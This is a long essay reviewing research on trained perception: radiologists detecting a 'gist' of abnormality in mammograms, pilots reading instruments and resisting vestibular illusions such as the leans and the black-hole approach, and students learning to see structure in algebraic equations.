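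Evans, Culpan and Wolfe (2019), in *Detecting the “gist” of breast cancer in mammograms*, used even earlier mammograms, taken three years before a cancer became visible. They tested American radiologists, British radiologists, and British radiographers, who are not doctors but have trained to read mammograms. All three groups did slightly but statistically reliably better than guessing, with a d′ of 0.21 or 0.22 and an AUC of 0.53 or 0.54.

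In a clinic, such images would be mixed with others that show visible cancers. When Evans and colleagues mixed them this way for another 18 American readers, the group could no longer reliably pick out the early images (a d′ of 0.13). Six of these readers worked only in breast imaging and read 6,000 to 8,000 mammograms a year. They had a d′ of 1 on the early images, almost as high as their 1.14 on visible cancers and nearly five times what the earlier groups achieved on their own set of early images. But the researchers singled out these six only after seeing the data, and they say someone should repeat the test with readers chosen in advance.

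### What radiologists might be detecting

One candidate is breast density, the proportion of glandular and fibrous tissue, because women with dense breasts have a higher risk of cancer. But in the 2016 experiments, the abnormality ratings barely correlated with density ratings from other radiologists (0.02 for pairs of breasts and 0.06 for single ones). Brennan and colleagues also found no significant difference in density between their normal mammograms and the other four types.

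Another possibility is that radiologists notice when the two breasts do not match. To test this, Evans and colleagues paired breasts from different women, so that even the normal pairs did not match. Performance fell from a d′ of 1.14 to 0.66 but stayed above chance. Symmetry may help, but radiologists do not need it, and they did just as well when they saw only one breast.

Fine detail mattered much more than broad patterns of light and dark. When the researchers filtered the images to keep only the fine detail, the radiologists' d′ was 0.97, close to the 1.06 for unfiltered images, but it fell to 0.26 when they kept only the broad patterns.

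They then cut out small patches, each covering about an eighth of a breast. Radiologists could distinguish lesion-free patches from either breast of a patient with cancer from normal tissue, with a d′ of 0.33 to 0.40. If eight patches carried independent information, together they would give a d′ of about 1 (0.35 × √8). But radiologists scored only 0.59 when they saw the whole breast opposite the cancer, so the patches probably repeat much of the same information, or radiologists combine it poorly.

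These results suggest that radiologists respond to the texture of the tissue across the whole breast. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression* supports this, since the features describe the texture of the whole image. Evans and colleagues suggest that genes that predispose a woman to cancer may also alter how her breast tissue looks, though they had no data to test this.

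Some researchers doubt that people can detect an abnormality without any idea where it is. Skog, Schofield and Meese (2025), in *Performance and confusion effects for gist perception of scenes*, mention a study that failed to replicate the original work and criticised its methods, and an experiment with university participants in which detection and localisation went together. Other researchers have found that radiologists can sometimes locate a lesion after half a second. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence* concludes that there are probably two types of gist, one that directs the eyes to a lesion and one that comes from the image as a whole. The best evidence for the second type comes from the opposite breast and from the early images, because they contain no visible lesion for a radiologist to glimpse by luck.

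### How useful is it for a single patient?

Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 women screened will develop breast cancer within three years. A reader with a d′ of 0.21 who was equally accurate on women who will and won't develop cancer would flag about 54% of those who will and 46% of those who won't. About 12 in 1,000 of the flagged women would develop cancer, compared with 10 in 1,000 of all women screened. That difference would be of very little use to a doctor. Evans and colleagues agree that the signal is too small for diagnosis, and suggest combining it with other risk factors, as doctors already do with breast density.

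A single radiologist's first impression is also unstable. In *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists rated the same mammograms twice, seeing each for half a second. The study measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.6 is the minimum acceptable. Only 13 radiologists agreed with their own earlier ratings at 0.6 or above, and none reached 0.75, the usual threshold for good reliability. Agreement between different radiologists was 0.31.

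*Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* found that radiologists' first impressions were not markedly more accurate with unlimited time than after half a second. Untrained people performed at chance even with unlimited time.

Some evidence suggests that a radiologist's vague suspicion can help predict later cancer. Brennan and colleagues cite studies of women who were recalled for further tests because something seemed wrong, although the radiologists could not locate a cancer. Over the next 3 to 10 years, these women were 1.4 to 6.6 times as likely to develop large or aggressive cancers as women who were not recalled. However, the radiologists had examined these mammograms in the normal way, so their suspicion may have come from something they saw during the search.

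On the five tests for a native representation, this kind of gist has a mixed record. It is available at a glance and extends to images that the radiologist has never seen before. It may also be hard to switch off. In *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention*, radiologists briefly saw a chest X-ray before an unrelated visual task. If the X-ray had a nodule on one side, it shifted their attention, even though it had nothing to do with the task. Untrained people showed no such effect. (When the X-ray was upside down, it unexpectedly shifted the radiologists' attention in the opposite direction.)

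But a sense that something is wrong, with no location or cause, is a poor basis for further thought. A radiologist with this feeling still has to search the whole image, whereas a chess player who recognises a familiar pattern has a candidate move to examine. The kind of gist that Kundel and Nodine described is more useful because it gives the radiologist a place to start.

### What radiologists miss

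Radiologists overlook many abnormalities even when they have plenty of time. Evans and colleagues cite studies in which North American screening missed 20 to 30% of breast cancers. *Discrimination of Radiologists' Experience Level Using Eye-Tracking Technology and Machine Learning* (Martinez, Ramirez-Tamayo and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that radiologists make errors on a third of abnormal chest exams. Most of these are perceptual errors, in which the radiologist fails to notice the abnormality rather than misinterpreting it.

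Some of these misses are due more to the image than to the reader. *Why we still miss breast cancers* reports that 9% to 38% of breast cancers may be visible in only one of the two standard views, where a reader can easily mistake them for normal tissue.

Eye tracking can show whether a radiologist never looked at a missed lesion or looked at it without recognising it. Better search habits might prevent the first type of error but would do little to prevent the second.

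*Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes the best-known demonstration that people can look at something in a medical image without seeing it. Researchers at Harvard asked 24 experienced radiologists to look for nodules in five CT scans of the lungs. Each scan was a stack of 100 to 500 cross-sectional images and contained about ten nodules on average. In the last scan, the researchers added a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, that faded in and out over five images. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it. They spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it.

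Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something obvious while attending to something else. The experiment does not show that expertise caused the radiologists to miss the gorilla. According to *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, none of the untrained people who did the same task saw it, so the radiologists did slightly better. The same paper argues that expertise can increase inattentional blindness in some circumstances, but notes that skilled basketball players are more likely than novices to spot the gorilla in a well-known video of people passing a ball.

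So many radiologists may have missed the gorilla partly because it was dark, while the nodules they were looking for were bright. The selectivity that experts acquire can be a problem when the unexpected object matters. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found five papers on this problem in radiology, some of which used clinically important findings, such as a large breast mass, instead of a cartoon gorilla. According to the same review, finding one abnormality can make radiologists less likely to notice another.

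The evidence on how experts' eye movements differ from trainees' is patchy. Martinez and colleagues summarise a 2017 review of 22 studies. The most common finding, reported by only ten of them, was that experts spent less time on an image. Two studies found that experts looked at more of the image, and two found that they looked at less.

Martinez and colleagues trained computer programs to tell experienced radiologists from trainees by their gaze. Their first experiment had only one experienced radiologist and one trainee, so a program could succeed by learning the habits of those two people. Their second had four of each, which is still very few for a conclusion about experience.

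### Visual illusions and transfer

If reading scans changed how radiologists see in general, the effects should show up outside medicine. Wincza, Hartley and colleagues tested this in *Specific visual expertise reduces susceptibility to visual illusions* (2025), with 44 experts in reading medical images and 107 students, mostly of psychology, medicine or radiography. Participants had to choose the larger of two shapes or the longer of two lines, in pictures designed to make the wrong one look larger or longer.

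The experts did better on three of the four illusions. The largest difference was on the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a circle looks bigger when small circles surround it than when large ones do. Experts chose correctly 49% of the time and students 29%. On the Ponzo illusion, where converging lines make one of two bars look longer, experts scored 61% and students 52%. On the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads distort the apparent length of a line, experts did better only when the real difference in length was large (96% against 87%). The groups did not differ reliably on the Shepard tabletops, two identical shapes that look different because of their orientation.

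The experts were far from immune. On the Ebbinghaus illusion, they did no better than someone choosing at random.

It is also unclear whether the experts' training caused the difference. The experts were about 36 years old on average and the students about 22. Age did not predict the results in the statistical analysis, but the groups differed so much in age that its effect is hard to separate from that of expertise. Experts who had more years of experience or viewed more images a day did not do reliably better, although one would expect them to if practice were responsible.

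People with unusual visual abilities might also be more likely to choose a career in radiology. Wincza and colleagues tested this by comparing 12 radiography students with 12 psychology students and found no significant difference, but a real difference could easily go undetected in groups that small.

Even if training did cause the improvement, the improvement may be limited to skills radiologists practise at work. Wincza and colleagues note that radiologists often judge the size of a tumour or blood vessel by eye and then measure it on the screen, which gives them immediate feedback. They also have to ignore the surrounding tissue. The Ebbinghaus illusion requires much the same skill, while the Shepard tabletops have no misleading surroundings to ignore. This would explain the results without any general change in perception. However, the tabletops were also the hardest of the four illusions,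 which may have hidden a difference.

Other experiments have mostly found little transfer. Radiologists are no faster than other people at finding Wally in a crowded picture, for example. Skog and colleagues found a similar limit in 14 surveyors who make maps from aerial photographs. The surveyors and 14 novices saw photographs for a tenth of a second and chose what each one showed from 14 options, such as a beach, a lake or a car park. The surveyors were significantly more accurate than the novices with aerial views, but their slightly higher scores with views from the ground were not significantly different. The surveyors and novices also tended to confuse the same kinds of scene, which suggests that the surveyors had become better at an ordinary skill without acquiring a new one.

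Basic abilities, such as detecting faint differences in shade, may transfer more. Sowden and colleagues found that experts in reading X-rays were more sensitive to contrast than novices. The novices also improved after ten days of practice, so this ability does not take a career to develop. The illusion study is consistent with some transfer of this kind, but it is weak evidence for a broader change in how radiologists see.

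### Training novices

Recent practice seems to matter more for gist than career length. In the 2019 study by Evans and colleagues, readers who had seen more mammograms in the past year were better at recognising the early images, and this accounted for about 20% of the variation between readers. Years of experience made no difference. The radiographers did as well as the radiologists, despite having less medical training. Both results suggest that people learn gist mainly from seeing many images, which raises the question of whether a complete beginner could learn it the same way.

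In *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023) gave 15 people with no medical background nine training sessions. The participants saw normal mammograms, mammograms with obvious or subtle lesions, and mammograms with no visible lesion that showed the breast opposite a cancer or were taken years before one. After each mammogram, they learned only its category, not where the lesion was or what to look for. The training adapted to each person's performance. Before and after it, they took a test of 200 mammograms, each shown for half a second. Twelve of the 15 improved on every type of abnormal mammogram, although they remained best at those with visible lesions.

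*Multiple expressions of “expert” abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning* reports a similar result with microscope images of tissue. After a brief course, 20 novices could detect abnormal tissue at above-chance levels in half a second, and could also identify the type of abnormality. Some aspects of their performance were related to how quickly they had learned what normal tissue looks like. The study suggests that radiologists and pathologists might learn to spot abnormalities better if their training put more emphasis on normal images.

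These courses show that people can begin to acquire medical gist without years of study or being told what to look for. But both tested half-second judgements, and a radiologist also has to find the abnormality, identify it, and decide what to do about it.

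## Trained perception in pilots

A pilot flying in cloud cannot see the ground and has to tell what the aircraft is doing from a panel of dials. Student pilots read the dials one by one and then combine the readings, while experienced pilots seem to need only a few brief glances. Short courses can teach people with no medical background some of a radiologist's skill, and researchers have tried the same approach with flying. Aviation is also a harder test of perceptual learning than chess or radiology, because a pilot's trained perception sometimes conflicts with a sense that everyone is born with.

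At least three perceptual skills in flying take long practice. One is reading the instrument panel as a single situation. In a climbing turn, the pilot has to recognise the combination of a tilted horizon on one dial, a rising altitude on another and a changing heading on a third. Another skill is matching the view from the cockpit to a chart, where roads and rivers are drawn as symbols, as if seen from directly above. Pilots also have to judge by eye whether they are too high or too low as they descend to a runway.

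### Training novices on charts and instruments

Kellman and Kaiser (1994), in *Perceptual Learning Modules in Flight Training*, tried to compress some of this experience into a few hours. They built two short perceptual training programs, each made up of many quick classification trials.

In the chart program, people watched 20-second films of Californian landscape, shot from a light aircraft 2,000 feet above the ground. After each film they chose which of three places on an aeronautical chart the aircraft was flying over, and then learned whether they were right. There were four groups of four people, one of pilots with 500 to 2,500 hours of flying and three of novices who had never flown. One group of novices received the kind of advice flying instructors give, for example that lakes and motorways make good landmarks while small roads can mislead. Another learned only what the symbols on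 the chart meant. The control group did 20 problems at the start and 20 at the end, with no training in between.

The novices who received advice did not do reliably better than those who received none, so Kellman and Kaiser combined the two groups. With only four people in each group, they could easily have missed a real benefit from the advice. The control group did not improve. Each person saw each of the 180 problems only once, so the trained groups could not have improved by memorising answers.

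The instrument program used pictures of the six main dials in a light aircraft, with arrows showing which way a needle or dial was moving. Ten students and four pilots sorted the pictures into seven flight situations: level flight, a climb, a descent, a level turn, a climbing turn, a descending turn, and a conflict between instruments that meant one had failed. Pilots rarely see such failures in flight, so they are hard to learn on the job. The students had less than five minutes of explanation beforehand. Everyone learned their score and average time only at the end of each block of 24 pictures.

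| | Charts | Instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of training | 180 trials in two 90-minute sessions | 216 trials in about an hour |
| Fall in response time, novices | 59% | 55% |
| Fall in response time, pilots | 61% | 58% |
| Trained novices' accuracy, compared with pilots in their first block | Higher | No reliable difference |
| Trained novices' speed, compared with pilots in their first block | Slightly faster, but not reliably | Faster |

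Training cut the pilots' response times by as much as the novices', and overall the pilots remained more accurate with the charts and faster with the instruments. The novices caught up only with pilots who had not yet had the training, so these results do not mean that a few hours of training can replace hundreds of hours of flying.

It is also unclear why the pilots improved so much. People who had read such dials for years more than halved their response times within an hour. They may have stopped improving before the experiment but still been able to improve with the right practice. Or they may have got used to reading still pictures with arrows on them, which are not found in cockpits. Clumsiness with the response keys is a less likely explanation, because everyone had practised with them beforehand. A control group could have helped to settle this, but the instrument experiment had none,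 and Kellman and Kaiser did not measure the control group's speed in the chart experiment.

The training produced quick judgements that extended to new cases, at least within the same stretches of California. Nobody in the study flew an aircraft afterwards or had to read the dials while doing something else, so the results cannot show that these judgements needed little attention. Kellman and Kaiser expected that they would need little, and saw the programs as a supplement to lessons in aircraft and simulators.

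### How experienced pilots read the panel

Researchers have recorded pilots' eye movements since the 1950s. Studies summarised in *Hidden Semi-Markov Models-Based Visual Perceptual State Recognition for Pilots* found that experts look at their instruments more often and more briefly than novices, and in a more orderly sequence. Pilots with these habits also tended to land better. *Visual scanning strategies in the cockpit are modulated by pilots’ expertise* cites a meta-analysis that found a similar pattern among experts in several fields, who looked more at the relevant areas and paused on them more briefly.

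Experts' shorter looks suggest that they read each dial faster, which is a fluency effect. A pilot could do this while still reading the dials one at a time, so eye movements give only weak support to the idea that experts see the whole panel as one pattern.

Novices can learn from experts' scanning habits. *Visual scanning strategies* also describes a study of air traffic control in which novices got better at spotting aircraft on conflicting paths when they saw an expert's eye movements drawn over the radar screen. Seeing the eye movements helped more than instructions alone.

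Even experienced pilots sometimes misread their most important dial, the attitude indicator, or artificial horizon. It shows how far the nose is up or down and how far the wings are banked. On the usual design, a small aircraft symbol stays fixed while the horizon behind it tilts, as the real horizon appears to do through the windscreen. People tend to assume that they control the part that moves, so a hurried pilot may steer the horizon as if it were the aircraft, and bank further instead of levelling out. *Leans Illusion in Hexapod Simulator Facilitates Erroneous Responses to Artificial Horizon* (van den Hoed, Landman et al., 2020) reports that pilots who had to level the wings from an unexpected bank turned the wrong way 4.5% to 8.7% of the time in earlier simulator experiments and 1.5% to 4.9% of the time in real aircraft, which is probably more often than a skilled reader mistakes the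 word "left" for "right".

### Why a turn can feel like level flight

Spatial disorientation is a false sense of the aircraft's position, attitude or motion relative to the earth. *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation* (2026) reports that it plays a part in an estimated 20% to 38% of fatal military flying accidents. It usually happens when pilots cannot see the horizon and must rely more on the inner ear, which contains two kinds of motion sensor.

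The semicircular canals detect rotation. Each is a ring of fluid with a flexible membrane across it. Stott (2013), in *Orientation and disorientation in aviation*, explains how they respond when someone starts turning, keeps turning at a steady rate, and then stops:

1. As the turn begins, the fluid lags behind the head and bends the membrane. The person correctly feels the rotation.
2. Once the rate of turn is steady, nothing keeps the membrane bent. It slowly springs back and the feeling of rotation fades, though the turn continues.
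3. When the turn stops, the fluid keeps moving and bends the membrane the other way. The person now feels a turn in the opposite direction.

The canals also miss slow rotation. In the laboratory, people notice a brief rotation only when it reaches about 2.5 degrees per second, and Stott expects the threshold to be much higher in flight, particularly for a distracted pilot. An aircraft rolling at 2 degrees per second would reach a 30-degree bank in 15 seconds, possibly without the pilot feeling the roll.

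The otolith organs detect gravity and straight-line acceleration but cannot tell them apart. In a well-flown turn, the two combine into a single force that pushes the pilot straight down into the seat, just as in level flight. This is why an airline cabin can feel level to passengers while the window shows the ground at an angle. A mechanical accelerometer would give the same reading, so this isn't a defect in the ear. Birds also depend on a clear view, and according to Stott, observers noticed that London's pigeons stayed on the ground during the city's smogs.

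Extra weight is the only clue that remains in a steady turn. If an aircraft keeps its height, the force on the pilot is 1/cos(θ) times normal gravity, where θ is the angle of bank. The force is 1.1 times normal at 25 degrees and twice normal at 60 degrees. But it is the same in left and right turns.

These limits produce several illusions. In "the leans", a pilot who has just come out of a turn feels that the aircraft is banked the other way, and may lean to compensate. In the "graveyard spiral", a distracted pilot does not notice the aircraft starting to bank. The aircraft loses height and then enters a steepening dive, though it still feels level to the pilot.

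### Whether experience changes the feeling

Experienced pilots still have these illusions. *Spatial disorientation and countermeasure training for next-generation aircraft* (Kim and Kirollos, 2026) compares surveys from four air forces, in which between 41% and 92% of military aircrew reported having had the leans. These percentages measure how many aircrew have ever noticed the illusion, not how often it occurs.

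A more precise method is to ask pilots to show how steeply they think they are banked. Tribukait, Bergsten and colleagues (2023), in *Visual measures of perceived roll tilt in pilots during coordinated flight*, took eight young fighter pilots up in a jet as passengers. Each pilot wore a mask that shut out everything except a glowing line, and kept adjusting the line so that it seemed level with the horizon. The jet made turns of about six minutes, banked at 60 degrees. The pilots indicated an average bank of 43 degrees at the start of these turns and about 22 degrees by the end.

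Non-pilots do worse in similar centrifuge tests. They usually feel 30% to 40% of the true tilt at first, and the feeling then fades almost to nothing. Pilots seem to have learned something that partly corrects the illusion, although people with a better sense of tilt may also be more likely to become pilots.

Three of the eight pilots felt a strong bank that faded, followed by a false bank in the opposite direction when the turn ended, as expected from the way the canals respond. Three others felt a fairly constant bank throughout, but two of these sometimes felt it in the wrong direction. Tribukait and colleagues think that pilots like these were judging the bank from their extra weight, which does not indicate the direction of a turn. On this interpretation, they learned from experience to use another cue, but the experience did not correct the canals' signal.

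Researchers have also trained this ability deliberately. *Influence of spatial orientation training in a centrifuge* (2024) describes an experiment in which eight pilots and student pilots had nine centrifuge sessions over three weeks, with feedback on how their weight related to the angle of tilt. Before the training, these eight and an untrained group of eight felt an average bank of 37 degrees across both groups during real 60-degree turns in darkness. Afterwards, the trained group felt 60 degrees, while the untrained group did not change.

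The training did not help with 30-degree turns, where the force is only about 15% more than normal and therefore harder to judge. The improvement on steep turns disappeared within two years. This looks more like a temporary recalibration than a new native representation, since most people keep the ability to read without retraining.

### Acting on the instruments

Since practice does not remove the illusions, instructors teach pilots to follow their instruments regardless of what they feel. Stott describes how pilots with the leans follow the artificial horizon and try to ignore a sensation that can be very distracting. The sensation often persists until they can see the real horizon, even though they know it is false. This resistance to belief is typical of mental modules.

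Van den Hoed and colleagues tested how well airline pilots can do this. Eighteen pilots did a distracting task in a moving simulator while the simulator tilted 3.5 degrees, too slowly for them to feel. The screens then went dark for about half a minute. The simulator rolled back to level quickly enough to feel, and the artificial horizon reappeared. The pilots had to level the wings immediately, using only that display. In most runs, the display showed a bank in the direction of the roll they had just felt, so they learned to trust the feeling. In four runs, it showed a 30-degree bank in the opposite direction.

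Seven of the 18 pilots steered the wrong way the first time this happened, but none did by the fourth time. The error rate over the four runs was 19.4%, compared with 6.9% in runs with the same bank on the display but no roll beforehand. Pilots with more than 10,000 flight hours made about as many errors as those with fewer than 5,000 (20% and 19%).

In another set of runs, the pilots felt the same roll but the display showed level flight. None of them steered away from level. In an earlier experiment in a real aircraft, non-pilots made errors 63% of the time in a similar situation. The settings differed, but the contrast suggests that pilots base their actions on the display. The false feeling caused trouble indirectly, by making them more likely to misread the display.

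The rapid improvement over four runs is encouraging, but nobody knows how long it lasts. The pilots may also have learned only to distrust that particular simulator. Carriot, Mackrous and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a neuroergonomic understanding of spatial disorientation*, cite research on a different illusion, in which forward acceleration feels like the nose pitching up. In that research, pilots flew better with repeated simulator practice but could still fail to recognise that they were having the illusion.

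This matters because a pilot who feels nothing unusual has no particular reason to check the instruments. Stott summarises a survey of British military accidents involving disorientation between 1983 and 2002. In 85% of cases, the crew had not recognised the problem by the time an accident was inevitable. Kim and Kirollos say the main aim of training is to turn unrecognised disorientation into recognised disorientation, which pilots can act on.

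In the early 1980s, the British Army began giving its helicopter pilots flights to demonstrate disorientation. Its rate of disorientation accidents then fell from 2.04 to 0.57 per 100,000 flying hours. But the army also fitted more instruments during this period, which may explain some of the fall.

### Adding a representation and replacing a sense

Research on pilots shows that people can acquire a new way of perceiving something without losing the old one. With practice, pilots can learn to read a panel of dials quickly, a skill nobody is born with, and this gives them a second source of information about the aircraft's attitude. But neither years of flying nor special courses have reliably stopped pilots from feeling a bank that isn't there, so the new skill hasn't replaced their inherited sense of balance. Training mainly changes whether they act on the instruments or on what they feel.

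Pilots can fly without the balance sense they were born with. Stott mentions an RAF transport pilot who lost all inner-ear balance function after taking an antibiotic and flew successfully for ten years before anyone diagnosed the loss. The pilot's vision and instruments were evidently enough to fly by.

People may also be able to learn to use new sources of information. Kim and Kirollos review experiments with vests that vibrate against the torso to indicate how the aircraft is tilted. With training, pilots could use the vibrations to judge pitch and roll, and similar systems helped them hover and land helicopters in poor visibility. Air forces have not yet widely adopted these vests, but the results suggest that adding new information is easier than removing an old illusion.

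But the two sources are not fully independent. The airline pilots' false sense of roll affected how they read the artificial horizon, so a sense can still interfere with the skill trained to correct it. Judged by the five tests for a native representation, reading the panel is fast and extends to new cases, and pilots can use "climbing turn" as a unit when deciding what to do next. But the errors on the artificial horizon show that reading the panel is less secure than reading text.

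### Landing by eye

Pilots judge a landing more by vision than by the inner ear, but vision can mislead them too. Most aim to descend at a steady angle of about three degrees. In *Eye position affects flight altitude in visual approach to landing* (Jacobs, Morice and colleagues, 2018), novices, trainees and certified pilots each flew 40 approaches on a laptop simulator. During eight of these, the researchers slowly raised or lowered the simulated eye position by 4 centimetres, which shifted the visible part of the cockpit against the scene outside. All three groups flew higher when the eye position was higher and lower when it was lower. This suggests that they judged their approach partly by where the runway appeared relative to the cockpit, and that certified pilots had not learned to do without this cue.

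The black-hole illusion is more dangerous. It occurs at night, when a pilot can see a lit runway but not the dark ground around it. The approach looks too steep, so the pilot descends and may hit the ground before reaching the runway. In the surveys that Kim and Kirollos compare, 36% to 60% of military aircrew reported experiencing it.

Researchers do not fully understand the cause. *Perception of Perspective Angles* suggests that people severely underestimate distance when they can judge it only by the runway's converging edges. Suppose a pilot is on a correct three-degree path and judges the height correctly, but thinks the runway is a quarter closer than it is. The path would then seem to slope at four degrees, and the pilot would descend to correct an error that did not exist.

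Long experience does not prevent this illusion. Fear of Landing's *Descending into Illusion* describes a 1969 Boeing study in which instructors with more than 10,000 flight hours made simulated approaches in black-hole conditions. Most flew much too low and crashed short of the runway unless they kept checking their altimeter and their guidance on the correct path. The aviation news site AVweb probably goes too far in saying that no training can stop pilots from experiencing the illusion, since a failure to find effective training does not prove that none is possible.

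A pilot with the leans can often notice that the feeling conflicts with the display. In a black-hole approach, the pilot is looking at the runway and using the same sense that works well by day, so the mistake may feel like an ordinary skilled judgement. The defence in both cases is to check the instruments, but in a black-hole approach the pilot has to do so without any feeling that something is wrong.

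## Seeing structure in mathematics

Unlike X-rays and cockpit dials, which show something about the physical world, equations use symbols that have meaning only by convention and follow rules that anyone can write down. Perception still matters in mathematics for more than reading the symbols, because a student who knows a rule has to notice where it applies, and equations with the same structure can look very different.

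An experienced adult sees at a glance that x is 8 in the equation x + 4 = 12. According to Kellman and Massey, students halfway through their first algebra course solved about 80% of such equations correctly but took about 28 seconds on each. The students knew to get x alone on one side and to do the same thing to both sides. To use this knowledge, they also had to see that the 4 was the term to remove and that removing it would turn the right-hand side into 12 − 4. Kellman and Massey think ordinary lessons teach facts and procedures well but neglect this skill of seeing structure.

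Slowness alone doesn't prove them right, since some of the 28 seconds must have gone on arithmetic, checking and entering the answer. Kellman's group therefore built a training program in which students practise recognising structure without solving equations.

### Training students to recognise legal steps

The program has the same format as the ones Kellman and Kaiser designed for pilots. On each trial, the student sees an equation and picks which of four others follows from it by a legal step. In one trial, the equation is 6y + 5x − 20 = 43, and these are the choices:

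- 6y − 20 = 43 − 5x, which is correct, because it comes from subtracting 5x from both sides
- 6y − 20 = 43 + 5x, where 5x has changed sides but kept its sign
- 6y − 20 = 43(−5x), which multiplies 43 by −5x instead of subtracting 5x
- 6y − 20 = 43 − x − 5, which splits 5x into an x and a 5

The student does not have to find x or y. The program shows whether the choice was right and, after a mistake, draws attention to the part of the equation that changed.

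Forty-two eighth and ninth graders used the program for two 40-minute sessions. Their accuracy on these trials rose from about 57% to 85%, and their time per trial fell from nearly 12 seconds to about 7. Although they had not practised solving equations during the training, their average solving time also fell, from about 28 seconds to about 12.5, and it was slightly shorter still two weeks later.

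Kellman and Massey say time on the trained task fell by "about 55%", but a fall from 12 seconds to 7 is only about 42%. The 55% figure matches the drop in solving times, and Bufford, Mettler and colleagues (2014) use it for that drop in *The Psychophysics of Algebra Expertise*.

Two earlier experiments, which Kellman, Massey and colleagues (2008) describe in *Perceptual learning and the technology of expertise*, had similar results.

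| | 30 students | 83 students | 42 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving time before training | 24.7 s | about 25 s | about 28 s |
| Fall in solving time | 47% | 32% | 55% |
| Accuracy in solving | 75% before, 77% after | about 65% throughout | about 80% before |
| Gain in speed still present | After 2 weeks (5 students retested) | After 3 weeks | After 2 weeks |

In the two earlier experiments, students solved equations faster after the training but not reliably more accurately. One would expect this from a fluency effect in students who already knew what to do.

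Neither of those experiments had an untrained group, and Kellman and Massey mention no comparison group for the 42 students either. Some of the improvement could have come from taking a similar test twice. Retesting is unlikely to explain all of it, because the students had been solving equations in class and for homework for months and were still slow, but nobody can say how much of the gain the training produced. Kellman and Massey founded a company to sell such programs to schools (*New math software targets ‘perceptual learning’*, eSchool News, 2012), so independent replications would be particularly valuable.

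The students were faster after training, but 12.5 seconds is still a long time to spend on a simple equation. They were far from reading equations the way a fluent reader reads words.

### How spacing changes the answer

Experiments without any training also provide evidence that algebra involves perception. By convention, people multiply before they add, so 2 + 3 × 4 is 14, not 20, however the symbols are spaced. In *How Abstract Is Symbolic Thought?*, Landy and Goldstone (2007) tested whether spacing still affects people's answers.

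They asked undergraduates to judge whether equations had to be true whatever numbers the letters stood for. One type of equation was a + b × c + d = c + d × a + b. If the letters stand for 1, 2, 3 and 4, the left side is 11 and the right side is 9, so the equation is false. Someone who wrongly adds first gets 21 on both sides and will call it true. Other equations had the same answer whether people added or multiplied first. For example, a + b × c + d = d + c × b + a is true either way.

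Landy and Goldstone then varied the spacing, placing either the letters to be multiplied close together, as in a + b×c + d, or the letters to be added, as in a+b × c+d. Where the order of operations mattered, students got 93.7% right with the helpful spacing. With the misleading spacing they scored 38.7 percentage points lower, or about 55%, which is barely better than guessing. Where the order did not matter, the difference was only 2 points. This means that the misleading spacing changed which operation students did first, rather than just making the equations harder to read or the letters harder to keep track of.

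The effect appeared in 43 of the 44 students whose results Landy and Goldstone analysed. It persisted even though the students learned after every equation whether they had been right. By the end of the session, after about 300 equations, the gap had shrunk only to 14 points. Some students realised that the spacing was misleading them and still could not ignore it. Grouping symbols by eye therefore comes close to passing the third test for a native representation, that a person cannot easily switch it off.

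Students might have treated the wide gaps as a kind of bracket, or relied on their habit of using spaces to separate words. Three further experiments used other cues to group the symbols. Ovals around parts of the equation had a strong effect, though ovals also look a little like brackets. Grouping terms by similar shape, or by using letters that are neighbours in the alphabet, such as p and q, had a weaker effect. With alphabetical neighbours, 36 people did better when the grouping was helpful, 14 did better when it was misleading, and 15 did equally well in both cases. The shape and alphabet results are harder to explain by brackets or word spacing.

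Spacing also affects plain arithmetic. In *Proximity and precedence in arithmetic*, Landy and Goldstone (2010) found that the physical size of an expression influences people's answers.

In most theories of mathematical reasoning, a person first turns the marks on the page into a string of symbols, ignoring their spacing, and then applies the rules to that string. Spacing should then make no difference, except perhaps by making a symbol hard to read. Landy and Goldstone propose instead that the visual system groups the symbols automatically and that reasoning starts from these groups. To check an equation, a person might first compare the two sides as wholes, then compare smaller groups if the wholes do not match, and look at single symbols only when necessary.

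This would usually work well, because spacing is usually helpful. People leave less room around multiplication signs than around plus signs when they write by hand, and many typesetting programs do the same. *A perceptual account of symbolic reasoning* reports that beginners in logic using an online tutoring program added spaces to their formulas in places that helped visual grouping. The spaces had no logical meaning, so students who had already worked out an answer did not need to add them.

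Visual processes explain only some of what people do with an expression. Landy, Jones and Goldstone (2008), in *How the appearance of an operator affects its formal precedence*, tested a model in which these processes drive calculation. As the model predicted, people attended more readily to multiplication signs than to plus signs, and narrow gaps drew their gaze in a similar way. But other results did not fit the model.

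### Training perception to do formal work

The mathematics educator David Kirshner and others have argued that teachers should discourage students from relying on how an expression looks, which would include its spacing. For example, a student who sees 4 + 4/2 + 2 may add the two 4s, add the two 2s, and divide to get 2, when the right answer is 8.

Landy, Goldstone and their colleagues argue instead that experts keep using perception when they learn the rules, but retrain it to group symbols the way the rules do. A student who has done this no longer needs to recall that multiplication comes first, because b × c stands out as a unit in a + b × c + d.

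*Mastering algebra retrains the visual system to perceive hierarchical structure in equations* reports evidence that learning algebra changes how people see equations. People who had mastered the order of operations attended to a part of an expression, such as b × c, as if it were a single visual object. People who had not mastered it sometimes grouped the symbols around the plus signs instead. The comparison cannot show whether learning algebra changed how people saw the expressions, as the title claims, or whether people who easily saw the right groups found algebra easier to learn.

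If learning does change perception in this way, it produces the kind of unit that the fifth test for a native representation requires. A person who sees b × c as one unit can move it to the other side of an equation, or replace it, without working out again which symbols belong to it.

### Perception or faster use of rules

The spacing experiments show that people use perception when they do algebra, but not that the training program improved that perception. Kellman's group argues that it did, because the students learned no new rules and did not practise solving equations. However, choosing a legal transformation is a step in solving an equation, and a student can do it by applying a rule. In the 2008 version of the program, students who made a mistake also had to identify which operation led to the right answer, so they were practising the rules as well as looking at equations. They might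 have become quicker at using the rules, or just more used to the look of equations, without seeing any more structure in them.

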